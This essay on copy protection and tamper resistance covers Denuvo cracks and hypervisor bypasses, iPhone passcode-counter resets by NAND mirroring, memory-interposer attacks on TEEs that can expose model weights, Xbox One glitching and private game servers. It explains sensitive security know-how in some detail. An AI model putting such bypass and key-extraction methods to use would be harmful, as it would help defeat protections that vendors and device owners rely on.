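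Publishers seldom release weekly sales figures, so Volckmann estimated sales from new Steam reviews and the number of active players, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains. He studied only single-player games. Steam accepts reviews only from people who have the game on their account, so pirates should not inflate the count. But reviews track copies sold better than they track revenue. If a publisher cuts the price after a crack, revenue may fall while reviews hold steady. Loyal buyers may also write more reviews than casual ones. If a crack draws away mainly casual buyers, reviews will fall less than sales, and the estimate of lost sales will be too low.

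The study's larger assumption is that the timing of a crack is unrelated to how well the game is selling. TweakTown quotes Volckmann as saying that he used "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If the assumption holds, sales of games that are still protected show roughly what the cracked ones would have earned. But crackers choose their targets, and they may prefer eagerly awaited games, which sell heavily at launch and then drop quickly. If so, some of the drop after an early crack would have happened anyway, and the study would count it as an effect of piracy.

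Volckmann looked for such a pattern and found none. Neither price nor ratings explained how quickly a game was cracked, according to heise online, and TechSpot reports that he found no other trait that predicted a quick crack. This is reassuring, but a sample of 86 games could easily miss a moderate effect. For part of the period, the timing of cracks depended heavily on one or two people. This makes the timing erratic, which helps the study, but one person's tastes could also influence the results.

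All 86 games had Denuvo, so the study compares cracked Denuvo games with uncracked ones. It cannot count customers who refuse to buy any game with Denuvo, and it doesn't subtract what publishers pay for the software, so the net benefit is smaller than the estimates. The estimates also cover only Steam, and a game that sells half its copies on consoles would lose a smaller share of its total revenue to a crack.

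### From months to a day and back

Denuvo's early versions resisted cracking long enough to discourage experienced groups. The Chinese group 3DM gave up cracking games because of it in early 2016, according to PC Gamer's *Denuvo brings legal action against one of its biggest enemies*, but by late 2017 Denuvo protected *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* for only a day. In July 2018, Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* credited much, perhaps most, of the cracking of Denuvo to one person, known as Voksi. He had just defeated version 4.9++ and admitted a personal grudge against the technology. Denuvo then took legal action against him.

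The delay between a game's release and its crack later grew long again, and very few people could crack Denuvo. According to Tom's Hardware, the job takes technical skill, stubbornness and free time, and is usually unpaid. GSMinfo reports that EMPRESS, for years the best-known Denuvo cracker, announced her departure in December 2025. In spring 2026, voices38 became the first to fully crack a Denuvo game released in 2025, *Doom: The Dark Ages*, roughly ten months after it came out.

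These dates depend as much on how many people are trying to crack Denuvo as on the software itself. When one person does most of the cracking, a lawsuit or a loss of interest can add months to the average time to crack, even if the protection hasn't improved. A publisher who chose Denuvo in 2025 was partly betting that nobody new would start cracking it.

### Answering from beneath the operating system

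The bet failed because pirates developed an unexpected method in late 2025 that leaves the protected game almost unchanged. In early 2026, they released a working copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its launch. *Crimson Desert* and *Life is Strange: Reunion* followed on their release days, according to TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy.

The method uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and can intercept some of a program's requests to the processor and supply its own answers. The pirates' version returns the answers a properly licensed computer would give, so Denuvo's checks still run and all pass.

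This is a bypass, whereas a full crack removes or disables the protection in the game's own code. In the earlier example, a routine subtracted a hardware value of 14 from a ticket value of 17. To crack the game, an attacker has to find that subtraction and hundreds of other disguised calculations, work out the correct result of each and write it into the code. A bypass takes less effort because the attacker makes the hardware value read 14 on every computer, and all the calculations then give the correct result. The attacker needs to know which details the game reads and what values it should get, but not how the game uses them.

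Obfuscation is a poor defence against this. However thoroughly Denuvo scrambles its own routines, it can only get facts about the processor through instructions that the processor provides. There are far fewer of these instructions than routines that use their results. The bypass is a form of code lifting in which the attacker also supplies the inputs that the code requires. Much of the work also carries over from one game to the next. A group called DenuvOwO released bypasses for more than 60 games, according to *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026).

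The bypasses also created risks for the people who used them. Early versions required users to turn off several Windows protections against malicious software and then install a hypervisor with more control over the computer than Windows itself. Even if its developers meant no harm, the hypervisor could contain a flaw that lets someone else take over the machine. The bypasses worked better on AMD processors than on Intel ones, where some users had serious problems with speed and stability. FitGirl, who distributes compressed versions of pirated games, at first refused to handle the bypasses. FitGirl accepted them after the developers removed some of the riskiest steps, but told TorrentFreak that users still needed to be careful.

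Many pirates therefore still wanted full cracks. voices38 cracked *Resident Evil Requiem* less than two months after the game's release. Maruccia reports in *Denuvo may have reached the end* that crackers had by then opened or bypassed nearly every known Denuvo game. The main exceptions were some virtual-reality titles without what pirates considered a proper release.

The effect on sales is unclear. *Resident Evil Requiem* sold five million copies in five days and another million by mid-March, even though a bypass had been available almost from the start. A game can therefore succeed without effective protection, but these figures don't show how many more copies this one would have sold with it. Volckmann's estimates come from years before these bypasses existed, and a bypass probably attracts fewer people than an ordinary crack because it requires them to weaken their computer's security.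 The loss from a bypass on release day may therefore be well below 20 percent, though nobody appears to have measured it.

### Irdeto's response

Irdeto told TorrentFreak that it was preparing stronger versions of Denuvo for the affected games, and that these would not slow games down or run beneath the operating system themselves. Denuvo could look for signs of an unfamiliar hypervisor, for instance by timing the processor's responses, since an intercepted request tends to take longer. It can't reject every hypervisor, because Windows uses one for some of its own security features.

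FitGirl suggested another option, a daily licence check. Games already contact Denuvo's servers periodically, and with a short interval a saved ticket would soon stop working. A daily check would also lock out customers whose internet connection failed, and FitGirl expected pirates to find a way round it. Such a check gives the defender more control only if the game really needs the server's answer. If the answer only allows the game to continue, an attacker can imitate it on the same computer.

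By October, the countermeasures were causing some delay. PlayGround.ru's *У Irdeto опять проблемы* reports that ARTIFACT, a newer bypass developer, had been absent for several weeks because improvements to Denuvo had forced changes to the hypervisor. ARTIFACT then returned with a bypass for a new *Final Fantasy* game, and by early November was fixing crashes in bypasses for *Phantom Blade Zero* and other games with the newest protection.

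### The suit against voices38

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it relies on the part of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo sues anonymous game cracker ‘voices38’ over alleged DRM circumvention*. The company wants damages and an order against circumventing its protection in any past, present or future game. voices38 replied on Reddit, "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal", according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

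Denuvo did not know who voices38 was and had no logs of its own. The company therefore turned to hosted services that voices38 might have used for other purposes: the chat service Discord, the forum site Reddit, and Valve, which runs Steam. It first asked the court to approve 46 requests for data. The judge questioned why Denuvo needed so many to identify one person, and the company cut the list to nine. The court approved these on 16 October, according to *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026).

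Denuvo learned little. IT之家's *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026) reported on 28 November that Discord had only the record of a deleted account, with no email address, phone number or network address. Reddit objected on free-speech and privacy grounds and supplied nothing. Valve handed over details of seven Steam accounts, one of them created on the same day as the Discord account, but Denuvo could not show that any belonged to voices38, who denied it. Denuvo has asked for 90 more days, until 15 March 2027, to identify and notify the defendant.

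The suit had a quicker effect on DenuvOwO, a group it did not name. DenuvOwO disbanded in late September, and a member reportedly gave the legal action as a reason. Sobiraj cites a forum user who suspected that the group's releases contained the source code of its hypervisor, which would make it fairly easy for others to continue its work. At about the same time, voices38 stopped being the only one able to remove recent versions of Denuvo completely, when a group called RUNE removed both Denuvo and a second protection, VMProtect, from *Assassin's Creed Mirage*. *Assassin's Creed Mirage Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that RUNE presented this as a proof of concept.

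GSMinfo reports that voices38 stopped releasing cracks for over a month right after Denuvo sued, but notes that nobody had confirmed the suit was the reason. In October, voices38 cracked two *Demon Slayer* games, and in November *Phantom Blade Zero*, less than a month after its release, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*.

| Game | Released | First bypass | Full crack |
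|---|---|---|---|
| *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* | Late 2017 | – | About a day |
| *Doom: The Dark Ages* | May 2025 | – | Roughly ten months |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | February 2026 | Hours | Under two months |
| *Phantom Blade Zero* | Autumn 2026 | About two weeks at most | Under a month |

Protection against bypasses may have recovered a little since early 2026, from hours to days in some cases, but full cracks have not become slower. If the loss declines steadily between Volckmann's estimates for week one and week six, a crack in week four costs about 11 percent of revenue. Denuvo would then have saved *Phantom Blade Zero* nearly half the revenue it would have lost to a first-week crack, minus whatever it lost to the earlier bypass. There are too few games to establish a trend, particularly while one person produces most full cracks and may stop at any time.

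### Objections from paying customers

Players have complained for years that Denuvo makes games stutter or lowers their frame rate. The company denies this, and TechPowerUp's *Denuvo Blames Gamer Toxicity for DRM Protection Hate, Dismisses Performance Concerns* reports that it has blamed much of the hostility on toxic behaviour among gamers. The company opened a Discord server to answer complaints, shut it after two days and later reopened it. PC Gamer accepts that many players have principled reasons to dislike such protections, but calls some of the performance claims dubious.

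The cracks have not settled how much Denuvo slows games down. One of voices38's testers found that the full crack of *Resident Evil Requiem* ran 11 frames per second faster on average than the bypassed version. But the bypassed version runs a hypervisor as well as Denuvo's checks, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from Denuvo. The tester also had an interest in making full cracks look better. A fair test would run the same release of a game on the same computer with and without the protection. The slowdown probably varies between games, because a virtualised routine that runs once at start-up matters much less than one that runs for every frame.

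Other drawbacks for customers are easier to establish. Someone who changes hardware can run into the activation limit, and someone without a connection may be unable to start a game they have paid for. A person with a fully cracked copy has neither problem. RSM's *Studie* refers to research at the Rotterdam School of Management suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it. The lower ratings could reflect anger at the protection even where it does no technical harm.

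The preservation objection is that many single-player games could become unusable for people who bought them when the servers close, as Tom's Hardware warns, while cracked copies would continue to work. Publishers can prevent this by removing Denuvo in an update, and TechSpot notes that some do so after the launch period. Volckmann's results suggest that removing it after three months would cost publishers very little, and heise online quotes his view that they might even gain sales from people who strongly dislike the protection.

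## Attempt limits and secure hardware inside the device

Denuvo runs on a processor that the customer controls, and the hypervisor bypass worked by falsifying that processor's responses. A company that designs its own chip can prevent this by putting the secret, and the code that uses it, in a part of the chip that the owner can't read or change. The owner has the device but can only send queries to that part, and a counter stored alongside the secret can limit the number of queries.

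### The passcode and the counter

An iPhone encrypts its storage with keys that depend on both the owner's passcode and the UID, a random key that Apple fuses into the main processor during manufacture. The processor can calculate with the UID, but no software can read it. An attacker therefore has to test every passcode guess on the phone itself. Copying the storage to a faster computer isn't enough, because the copy doesn't include the UID, which is far too long to guess.

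Apple makes the calculation slow enough that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds. At that speed, trying every six-character passcode made of lower-case letters and digits would take more than five and a half years. But trying every six-digit code would take only 22 hours, and every four-digit code only 13 minutes, so codes that short also need a limit on attempts.

Under iOS 9, which Apple released in 2015, the phone made the user wait about five seconds after five wrong codes. Further mistakes raised the delay to one minute, then 5, 15 and 60 minutes. A thief who could try one code an hour would have needed nearly 14 months to try all 10,000 four-digit codes. Owners could also set the phone to erase its data after ten wrong codes, which left a thief a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit code.

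### Resetting the counter on an iPhone 5c

In February 2016, the FBI said it could not unlock an iPhone 5c that had belonged to a terrorism suspect. It asked Apple to write a version of iOS without these limits, and Apple refused. The government obtained a court order but dropped the case in March, saying it had found another way to unlock the phone. Several experts had suggested copying the phone's memory chip, trying a few passcodes and then restoring the chip's earlier contents, but FBI director James Comey said this method didn't work.

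The iPhone 5c kept its UID safe inside the processor but stored its count of wrong passcodes in an ordinary flash memory chip. In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, Skorobogatov (2016) describes how he heated this chip, cut it free from its glue and wired it to a connector so that he could move it between the phone and a reader he had built. He recorded the signals between the chip and the processor to work out their undocumented commands. The parts cost less than $100.

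The phone took about 35 seconds to start. Skorobogatov then entered six codes, after which the phone imposed its one-minute delay. He switched it off, which took about ten seconds, and spent 30 to 60 seconds writing the old contents back to the chip. The phone then allowed six more attempts. He puts the average cycle at 90 seconds, so a search of all four-digit codes would take

(10,000 / 6) × 90 s = 150,000 s, or about 42 hours

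The paper rounds this to 40 hours. On average, the search would find the code in half that time.

Working copies of the chip would make the search faster, because the attacker could restore one copy while using another. A simple copy did not work, because the phone also used hidden pages of memory and concealed part of its commands in very short bursts of data. Once Skorobogatov reproduced these, the phone accepted the copy. He estimates that each cycle would take 45 seconds with several copies, so the search would take about 21 hours for a four-digit passcode and 87 days for a six-digit one.

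These times are projections, since he demonstrated the reset without searching through all the codes. They look optimistic for work done by hand, because starting the phone and switching it off takes 45 seconds, which leaves no time to type six codes or swap the chips. If that took another 30 seconds per cycle, the faster search would last about 35 hours. Skorobogatov suggests automating these steps. At the slower speed, the attack would still reduce a search of nearly 14 months to a day or two, and it works even if the owner has turned on erasure.

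### Moving the counter out of reach

The iPhone 5c counted correctly, but its owner could replace the memory that held the count. In current iPhones, a small separate processor inside the main chip handles the passcode. Devices released since autumn 2020 pair this processor with a special storage chip that has its own key and detects physical tampering. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes what happens at each attempt:

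1. The secure processor combines the passcode with the UID and sends the result to the storage chip over an encrypted link.
2. The storage chip adds one to its counter.
3. If the count now exceeds the limit, which is ten on an iPhone, the chip erases a value that the phone needs to decrypt the owner's data.
4. Otherwise, the chip checks the passcode. If it is right, the chip releases the value and sets the counter back to zero.

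The chip counts an attempt before checking it, so an attacker can't avoid using up an attempt by cutting the power after a wrong code. Restoring the main flash memory doesn't help either, since it no longer contains the counter. Moving the storage chip to another phone doesn't work because that phone has a different UID.

Ten guesses give a thief a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit code. NIST lets websites allow 100 guesses, so a thief holding the phone may get fewer than an online attacker. But owners who forget their passcode can also lose their data.

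### Running a whole program out of the owner's sight

Trusted execution environments (TEEs), like the one in which SafeKeeper checks passwords, can protect entire programs as well as small, fixed tasks like a passcode check. They are meant to keep computations both correct and private, according to *TEE.fail*, a paper from researchers at Georgia Tech and elsewhere. Intel, AMD and Nvidia offer TEEs for servers. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt a protected program's data before sending it to the memory chips, and stop the operating system from reading it.

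Before sending a secret to a TEE, a remote party needs evidence that the TEE is genuine and runs the right program. Remote attestation provides this evidence in a signed statement. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the remote party can trace to the manufacturer. The statement also includes a random number chosen by the remote party, so nobody can reuse an old statement. The remote party sends the secret only if the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the approved program.

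An AI company could install a model in a customer's own building by shipping the weights in encrypted form and releasing the decryption key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) running the company's software. The customer would then have only black-box access to the model, even though it ran on their own machines. Film services already use TEEs to keep their keys from viewers, and app makers can use them to protect models on phones. The company's software could also limit the number of queries, as long as it stored the count where the customer could not reset it to an earlier value.

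### Reading the traffic to memory

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the newest server TEEs. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to the machine and an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The TEE.fail team built theirs from ordinary parts for less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025).

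The recorded traffic is encrypted, but SC Media notes that Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. In a simplified case, a signing program might process its secret key one bit at a time and write one of two values to a fixed address, depending on the bit. The recording would then contain two encrypted values in the same pattern as the bits of the key, and the observer would only need to work out which value stood for 1.

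With this method, the researchers extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. In some cases they obtained the attestation key of a fully updated machine that still counted as trustworthy. Someone with this key can sign a false statement that an ordinary program is running in a TEE, and the remote party will send that program the weights or the film key. The researchers also used extracted keys to undermine Nvidia's protection and run AI workloads outside any TEE. An attacker can sign many false statements with one stolen attestation key until the manufacturer revokes it, and the manufacturer may not know about the theft.

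Two other attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier, both on older DDR4 memory. WireTap also recorded memory traffic and obtained an attestation key from SGX, an older Intel TEE. Battering RAM used an interposer costing about $50 to redirect the processor's memory requests. This let the attacker read and change protected data on SGX and make an altered virtual machine pass attestation on SEV-SNP.

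Intel and AMD said that physical attacks fell outside the protection they had promised, and neither planned a fix for TEE.fail. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes that protection as applying even if an attacker has completely taken over the server's operating system. The promise covers software attacks, so it may be enough for a cloud customer who is worried about hackers and trusts the data centre's staff. It is much less useful to an AI company that wants to install its model in a customer's building, because that customer has the time and physical access to attach an interposer.

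Some attacks do not need an interposer. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which defeated one of SEV-SNP's protections through software alone in 2023, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by observing how encrypted data changed. Manufacturers can sometimes stop software attacks with an update, but they would have to redesign their memory encryption to stop an interposer from detecting repeated values.

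### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that whoever holds a copy will eventually defeat its protections. Chen (2019) explained in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about the console's design, that Microsoft's engineers could not trust any data read from the flash memory, the hard drive or even the main memory. The firmware company 3mdeb, whose engineers heard the talk, reported in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) that Microsoft treated the console's owner as the attacker and assumed that anyone might tap or replace any part except the main chip.

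Console makers often sell their machines below cost and earn the money back on games, so piracy can threaten the business. Microsoft therefore aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. It did not try to stop someone with the equipment of a semiconductor laboratory. A $600 price should deter a customer who would pirate only a few games. But a customer who would otherwise buy 50 games at $60 each would still save $2,400 after paying for the modification, though they might lose access to online play.

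The main chip decrypts each game and encrypts it again with a different key before storing it in memory. A tap like the one Huang used on the original Xbox would therefore have recorded only encrypted data. A separate security processor checks each stage of the start-up and stops owners from going back to older software with known flaws. Start-up begins with the boot ROM, a small program built permanently into the chip. Only the boot ROM can use the console's most important key, and the chip blocks access to that key once the boot ROM has finished.

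RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk summary, calls the later layers of software "disposable". Microsoft can replace each layer and change its keys, so someone who breaks one version can't automatically decrypt or run the next. This helped against a 2024 attack called Collateral Damage. The attack gave users full control of the part of the system that runs apps, but De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports that it did not allow piracy. Microsoft fixed the flaw and removed from its store the app that the attack used, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

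The attack did have some lasting effect. A commenter who helped write it says in a Hacker News thread started by crtasm, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, that other researchers went on to obtain decrypted game files. This did not let people run pirated games on ordinary consoles, but it means that some of the console's protected data was exposed before 2026.

In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, the first successful attack on the boot ROM. He briefly disturbed the chip's power supply at two moments during start-up, which made the processor skip some of its protections and run his code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about 1 percent for each disturbance, or 1 in 10,000 for both together. If each attempt took one second, success would take nearly three hours on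 average. Finding the right timing had required millions of restarts. Microsoft could hardly have limited restarts with a counter, because ordinary owners restart their consoles too.

Microsoft can't repair the boot ROM with an update. But Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) reports that the attack works only on the 2013 model and requires several changes to its hardware. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* mentions speculation that someone could build the method into an add-on chip. If such a chip cost less than $600, the 2013 model would no longer meet Microsoft's original aim. This would make little difference to sales, since Microsoft stopped making the Xbox One in 2020. The Xbox One's boot ROM lasted more than 12 years before being broken, compared with four months for the original Xbox.

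Some of that time may reflect a lack of interest. Xbox One owners could turn on a developer mode and run their own software without hacking the console, much as PlayStation 3 owners could once install Linux. One commenter in the Hacker News thread suggests the console had too few exclusive games to attract many attackers. Nobody can measure how much these factors mattered, but the effort Gaasedelen needed suggests the design would have delayed a larger group too.

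### A limit without a log

Secure hardware with a separate key in each device can make an attacker repeat much of the work for every device, and it can also limit the number of queries. But each device counts only the queries made to it. A gang that tried ten random four-digit codes on each of 1,000 stolen phones would unlock one on average, and more if it chose popular codes. A website's log could expose this kind of attack, but nobody compares the counts from separate phones.

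Microsoft also could not watch Gaasedelen's millions of restarts. A device can report to its maker when it goes online, and the Xbox One does so through attestation. According to another commenter in the thread, Microsoft may still be able to recognise a modified console when it connects to Xbox Live. But an attacker can keep the console offline while working on it. The maker can prevent that only by making the device useless without a connection, which means relying on a server for part of what the device does.

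## Moving game logic to servers

Three common designs range from keeping almost none of a game on the maker's servers to keeping nearly all of it there. With an online licence check, the maker ships the whole game and the server only gives permission to play, as Denuvo's servers do when they issue a ticket. With an authoritative server, the customer's program, called the client, draws the picture and sends the player's actions, while the server applies the rules and keeps the official record of characters, items and places. With streaming, the game runs in a data centre, which receives button presses and sends back video.

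| Design | What the player holds | What an attacker can study offline | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online licence check | The complete game | Everything, including the code that asks for permission | The maker's records of who owns a licence |
| Authoritative server | The client, with its graphics, sound and maps | The client and recordings of its traffic | The server's rules, random draws and stored data |
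| Streaming | A video player | Recordings of the picture and sound | The program and all its files |

Streaming reveals the least, but only if the publisher doesn't also sell the game as a download, which most do. It is also expensive, because every active player needs a share of a powerful computer in the data centre, and it adds delay, because each button press has to travel there before the picture can change. Many games mix the other two designs, so it can be hard to tell from outside how much a server does.

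### SimCity

Electronic Arts (EA) released the city-building game *SimCity* in March 2013 and required a constant internet connection, even for people playing alone. Overloaded servers kept many buyers from playing for the first few days, according to GameSpot's *SimCity servers aren't required, offline mode possible*. Lucy Bradshaw, who ran the game's studio, Maxis, had defended the requirement in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Maxis*. She said the game moved a significant amount of its calculations from the player's computer to the servers.

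An unnamed Maxis employee contradicted her, saying that the servers did none of the computation for a player's own city, according to Tom's Hardware's *Maxis Insider Says Taking SimCity Offline Not Too Difficult*. GameSpot reports that the same person said the servers took several minutes to process an update, which would be far too slow to run a city second by second.

Anyone with a copy could test the claim, and the modder Azzer did. Azzer removed the timer that ended a session after the connection failed, and the city kept running indefinitely. The same modification replaced the displayed population with the number of residents the game actually simulated. Kotaku quotes Azzer's figures of about 15,000 for large cities that had supposedly held 100,000. Azzer then examined the data passing between the game and EA's servers. MCV's *Bradshaw’s "straight answers" challenged by SimCity modder*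 reports that Azzer concluded an ordinary PC could do all the servers' calculations, even for a whole region of cities.

However, the modified game could not save cities or exchange anything between neighbouring ones. In *SimCity Update*, Bradshaw (2013) wrote that the servers' tasks included keeping the region's shared state up to date, handling gifts between players, adjusting prices in a global market and checking that saved cities were legitimate. She also conceded that Maxis could have built a limited offline mode but had rejected the idea because it didn't fit the studio's vision. That same month, the game's Twitter account had called offline play "just not possible", according to GamesRadar's *SimCity owners getting the offline mode they (thought they) want(ed)*.

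Maxis then built an offline mode. Fox (2014), the lead engineer, reported that the work took more than six and a half months. His team rewrote the server's regional code from Java into C++ and moved it into the client. They changed how cities were saved and loaded, retuned the trade between cities, and made the regional simulation light enough for slower computers. They also had to remove the global market, the leaderboards and other multiplayer features without damaging the online version. EA released the update in March 2014, about a year after the game's release.

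EA's original claim was therefore true of the region but not of the city. The city simulation ran on the player's computer and was stopped only by a simple timer, which Azzer could disable within days of the launch. The code for the regional simulation was on the server, so nobody could make it run offline by deleting a check. The six and a half months are a rough measure of the work needed to replace that code, for a team that had the original.

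### Diablo III with and without a server

Blizzard's action game *Diablo III*, released for PC in May 2012, kept more on the server, including players' characters and items. In PC Gamer's *Diablo 3 game director on lack of offline mode*, director Jay Wilson explained that offline play would require putting a copy of the server software on each player's computer. He said *Diablo II* had done essentially this, which made it much easier to hack and led to widespread cheating and duplicated items.

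Blizzard had also planned to make the console versions online-only, but found that many console owners never connected their machines, as Watts reports in *Online-only Diablo 3 for consoles considered, but dropped*. From September 2013, customers could therefore buy the same game in a version that kept saved characters on their own console.

Players were soon duplicating items and giving them outrageous statistics. CinemaBlend quotes a Blizzard community manager who linked this to offline play, because nobody verified the saved files. The cheating also affected honest players. One popular hack altered a gem that increases the experience points earned per kill, and everyone in a group shared those points. Kotaku Australia quotes a player who went from level 300 to level 950 in five seconds after a stranger joined his game.

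Blizzard told the site that it could not completely stop console hacking while it allowed offline play. It checked each character's equipment on loading, rejected items beyond the legal limits, and planned to cap the gem at rank 100. Such a check can detect an impossible item but not a perfect duplicate of a legal one. A server that kept its own record of every item could reject both.

This evidence consists of complaints and company statements, with no count of cheaters on either side. But consoles are generally harder to modify than PCs, so the hardware should have made the console versions safer. Instead, they had the worse problem with forged items, which is a good sign that the location of the saved data mattered.

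### Cheats that use what the client must know

The PC version still had cheats. In *D3 hacked items in the PSN?*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, one player says PC users faced only map hacks and "rampant botting". A few forum comments can't show how common these were, but an authoritative server alone does not prevent either cheat.

A map hack displays parts of the map, or opponents, that the game is supposed to hide. It works if the server has sent the hidden information and relies on the client not to show it. The server can send less, but it has to allow for network delay. If two players run towards the same corner at five metres a second, and their messages take a tenth of a second to arrive, they are a metre closer than their screens show. If the server waited until they could see each other, opponents would appear suddenly. The server therefore has to send positions slightly before the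 players can see each other, and a modified client can display them as soon as they arrive.

A bot is a program that plays in a person's place, and an aimbot only takes over the aiming. Both can use the same information an honest player has and send actions that the rules allow. The server can reject a shot through a wall, but an accurate shot looks the same whether a person or a program aimed it. Streaming the game as video would stop map hacks, because data about hidden objects never reaches the player's machine, but a program could still analyse the video and send button presses. The operator therefore has to look for inhuman patterns in its logs and ban the accounts.

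### Rebuilding a server from the outside

A private server is run by outsiders who have rebuilt or obtained the server side of an online game. If they have only the client, they must first learn its protocol, the set of messages it exchanges with the official server.

They first record traffic while performing simple actions. Suppose a player buys one apple and the client sends the numbers 23, 42, 1. When the player buys three apples, it sends 23, 42, 3, and for one pear it sends 23, 43, 1. The first number probably means "buy", the second identifies the item and the third is the quantity. If the traffic is encrypted, they can read the messages inside the client before it encrypts them, because they control the computer running the client.

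The client's code often removes much of the guesswork, because it must contain instructions for reading every kind of message it might receive, including kinds nobody has recorded. *Diablo III* made these instructions especially easy to recover. A project on GitHub describes how a short script could extract the definitions of the game's messages from two of its program files and turn them back into readable text.

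The outsiders then write a program that sends suitable replies, and change the client to connect to their address. At first the program may only accept a login and place a character in an empty field. They still have to supply everything that should happen there.

The protocol shows how the server announces a result but seldom how it reached it. When a monster dies and leaves a sword, the client receives a message that a sword has appeared. The list of other things the monster could have left, and the chance of each, stays on the server. Outsiders can estimate a chance by recording many kills. If an item appears with probability p, an estimate from n kills has a typical error of

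√(p(1 − p)/n)

If an item drops once in 100 kills, recording 10,000 kills gives an estimate with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. An item that drops once in 10,000 kills has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in those recordings. Estimating its rate with the same relative accuracy would take about a million kills. Players can pool their recordings, but only while the official server is running.

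The scripts that control characters and events are even harder to reconstruct. If a monster changes its behaviour only when four players attack it at night, outsiders will learn this only if someone happens to record it. They can't recover other customers' accounts and characters from the client either. The game designer Raph Koster writes in *Requiring online for single-player* that reviving a dead server will mean "reverse engineering every rule and bug". Unless someone leaks the original, builders of private servers fill the gaps from memory, old videos and players' guides, or by guessing.

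For *Diablo III*, the Russian group Blizzless published a server in August 2022, ten years after the game came out. Fossbytes' *Diablo 3 Server Emulation Crack Released After 10 Years* reports that it let people play all five acts of the story offline. *SimCity*'s timer, by comparison, lasted only days. Difficulty does not explain the whole difference, because most people who wanted to play *Diablo III* could buy it, and few may have worked on a replacement server.

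### bnetd

A server is much easier to replace if it is only used to match players with one another. Blizzard opened Battle.net in 1997 as a free service where owners of games such as *StarCraft* could chat, find opponents and record their results. The games could also run over a local network without it, so they contained their own rules. Volunteers frustrated with the service wrote a substitute called bnetd.

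The Eighth Circuit, a US appeals court, described the bnetd developers' methods in *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (2005). One developer, Ross Combs, logged communications between the games and Battle.net, and tried to disassemble a game to learn how it protected passwords. Another, Rob Crittenden, took apart the game's files to see how it displayed advertisements. They also distributed a small program that made it easier to connect a game to a bnetd server.

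Battle.net also used a licence check. The game and the server exchanged random numbers, and the game combined them with its CD key, the code printed on its case, to produce an encrypted reply. Battle.net then checked that the key was valid and that nobody else was using it. Blizzard kept its method for validating keys secret, but the volunteers didn't need it because their server reported every key as valid and the games accepted that response.

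Blizzard sued, and in September 2005 the court ruled in its favour. It held that bnetd circumvented an access control, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids, and that the volunteer developers had given up any right to reverse engineer the games when they clicked "I Agree". The Act makes an exception for people who need to make their own program work with another, but the court refused to apply it because pirated copies could run on bnetd servers. The developers could not reject pirated copies without knowing how Blizzard recognised them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that helped represent them, called the decision dangerous for competition and consumer choice in a statement preserved on the Interesting People mailing list.

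By then, the developers had published bnetd's source code, and others had used it to build more servers. A rebuilt server is itself software that people can copy, so a ruling against its developers doesn't remove the copies already in circulation.

### World of Warcraft and City of Heroes

In Blizzard's *World of Warcraft*, the server controls the monsters, tasks and rewards in a world that thousands of players share, so builders of private servers have to reproduce far more than bnetd did. Many of their players wanted the game as it was before later expansions changed it, which Blizzard had stopped offering. Nostalrius, a free server of this kind, closed in April 2016 after Blizzard's lawyers threatened to sue. Its volunteers claimed 800,000 registered accounts, about 150,000 of them active. Blizzard opened its own version of the original game, *World of Warcraft Classic*, in 2019. The demand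 for private servers may have influenced that decision, though Blizzard had other commercial reasons for it.

Turtle WoW, which opened in 2018, also started from the original game but added new material. It was free to play but gave donors in-game rewards. GosuGamers' *Blizzard files lawsuit against Turtle WoW* reports that Blizzard sued its operators on 29 August 2025, accusing them of building a whole business on copyright infringement. PC Gamer's *Blizzard wins injunction against vanilla World of Warcraft private server* reports that the team asked Blizzard to create a licence for fan servers.

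In April 2026, a federal court in California issued a permanent injunction in Blizzard's lawsuit over the Turtle WoW server, and the two sides announced a confidential settlement. MMOHuts' *Blizzard wins Turtle WoW lawsuit as both sides reach confidential settlement* reports that the judge ruled for Blizzard on all seven claims, but Icy Veins' *Turtle WoW Is Over* describes the injunction as something the defendants agreed to. If so, the ruling doesn't show how a court would decide a contested case about a server like Turtle WoW. The server shut down shortly after 15 May.

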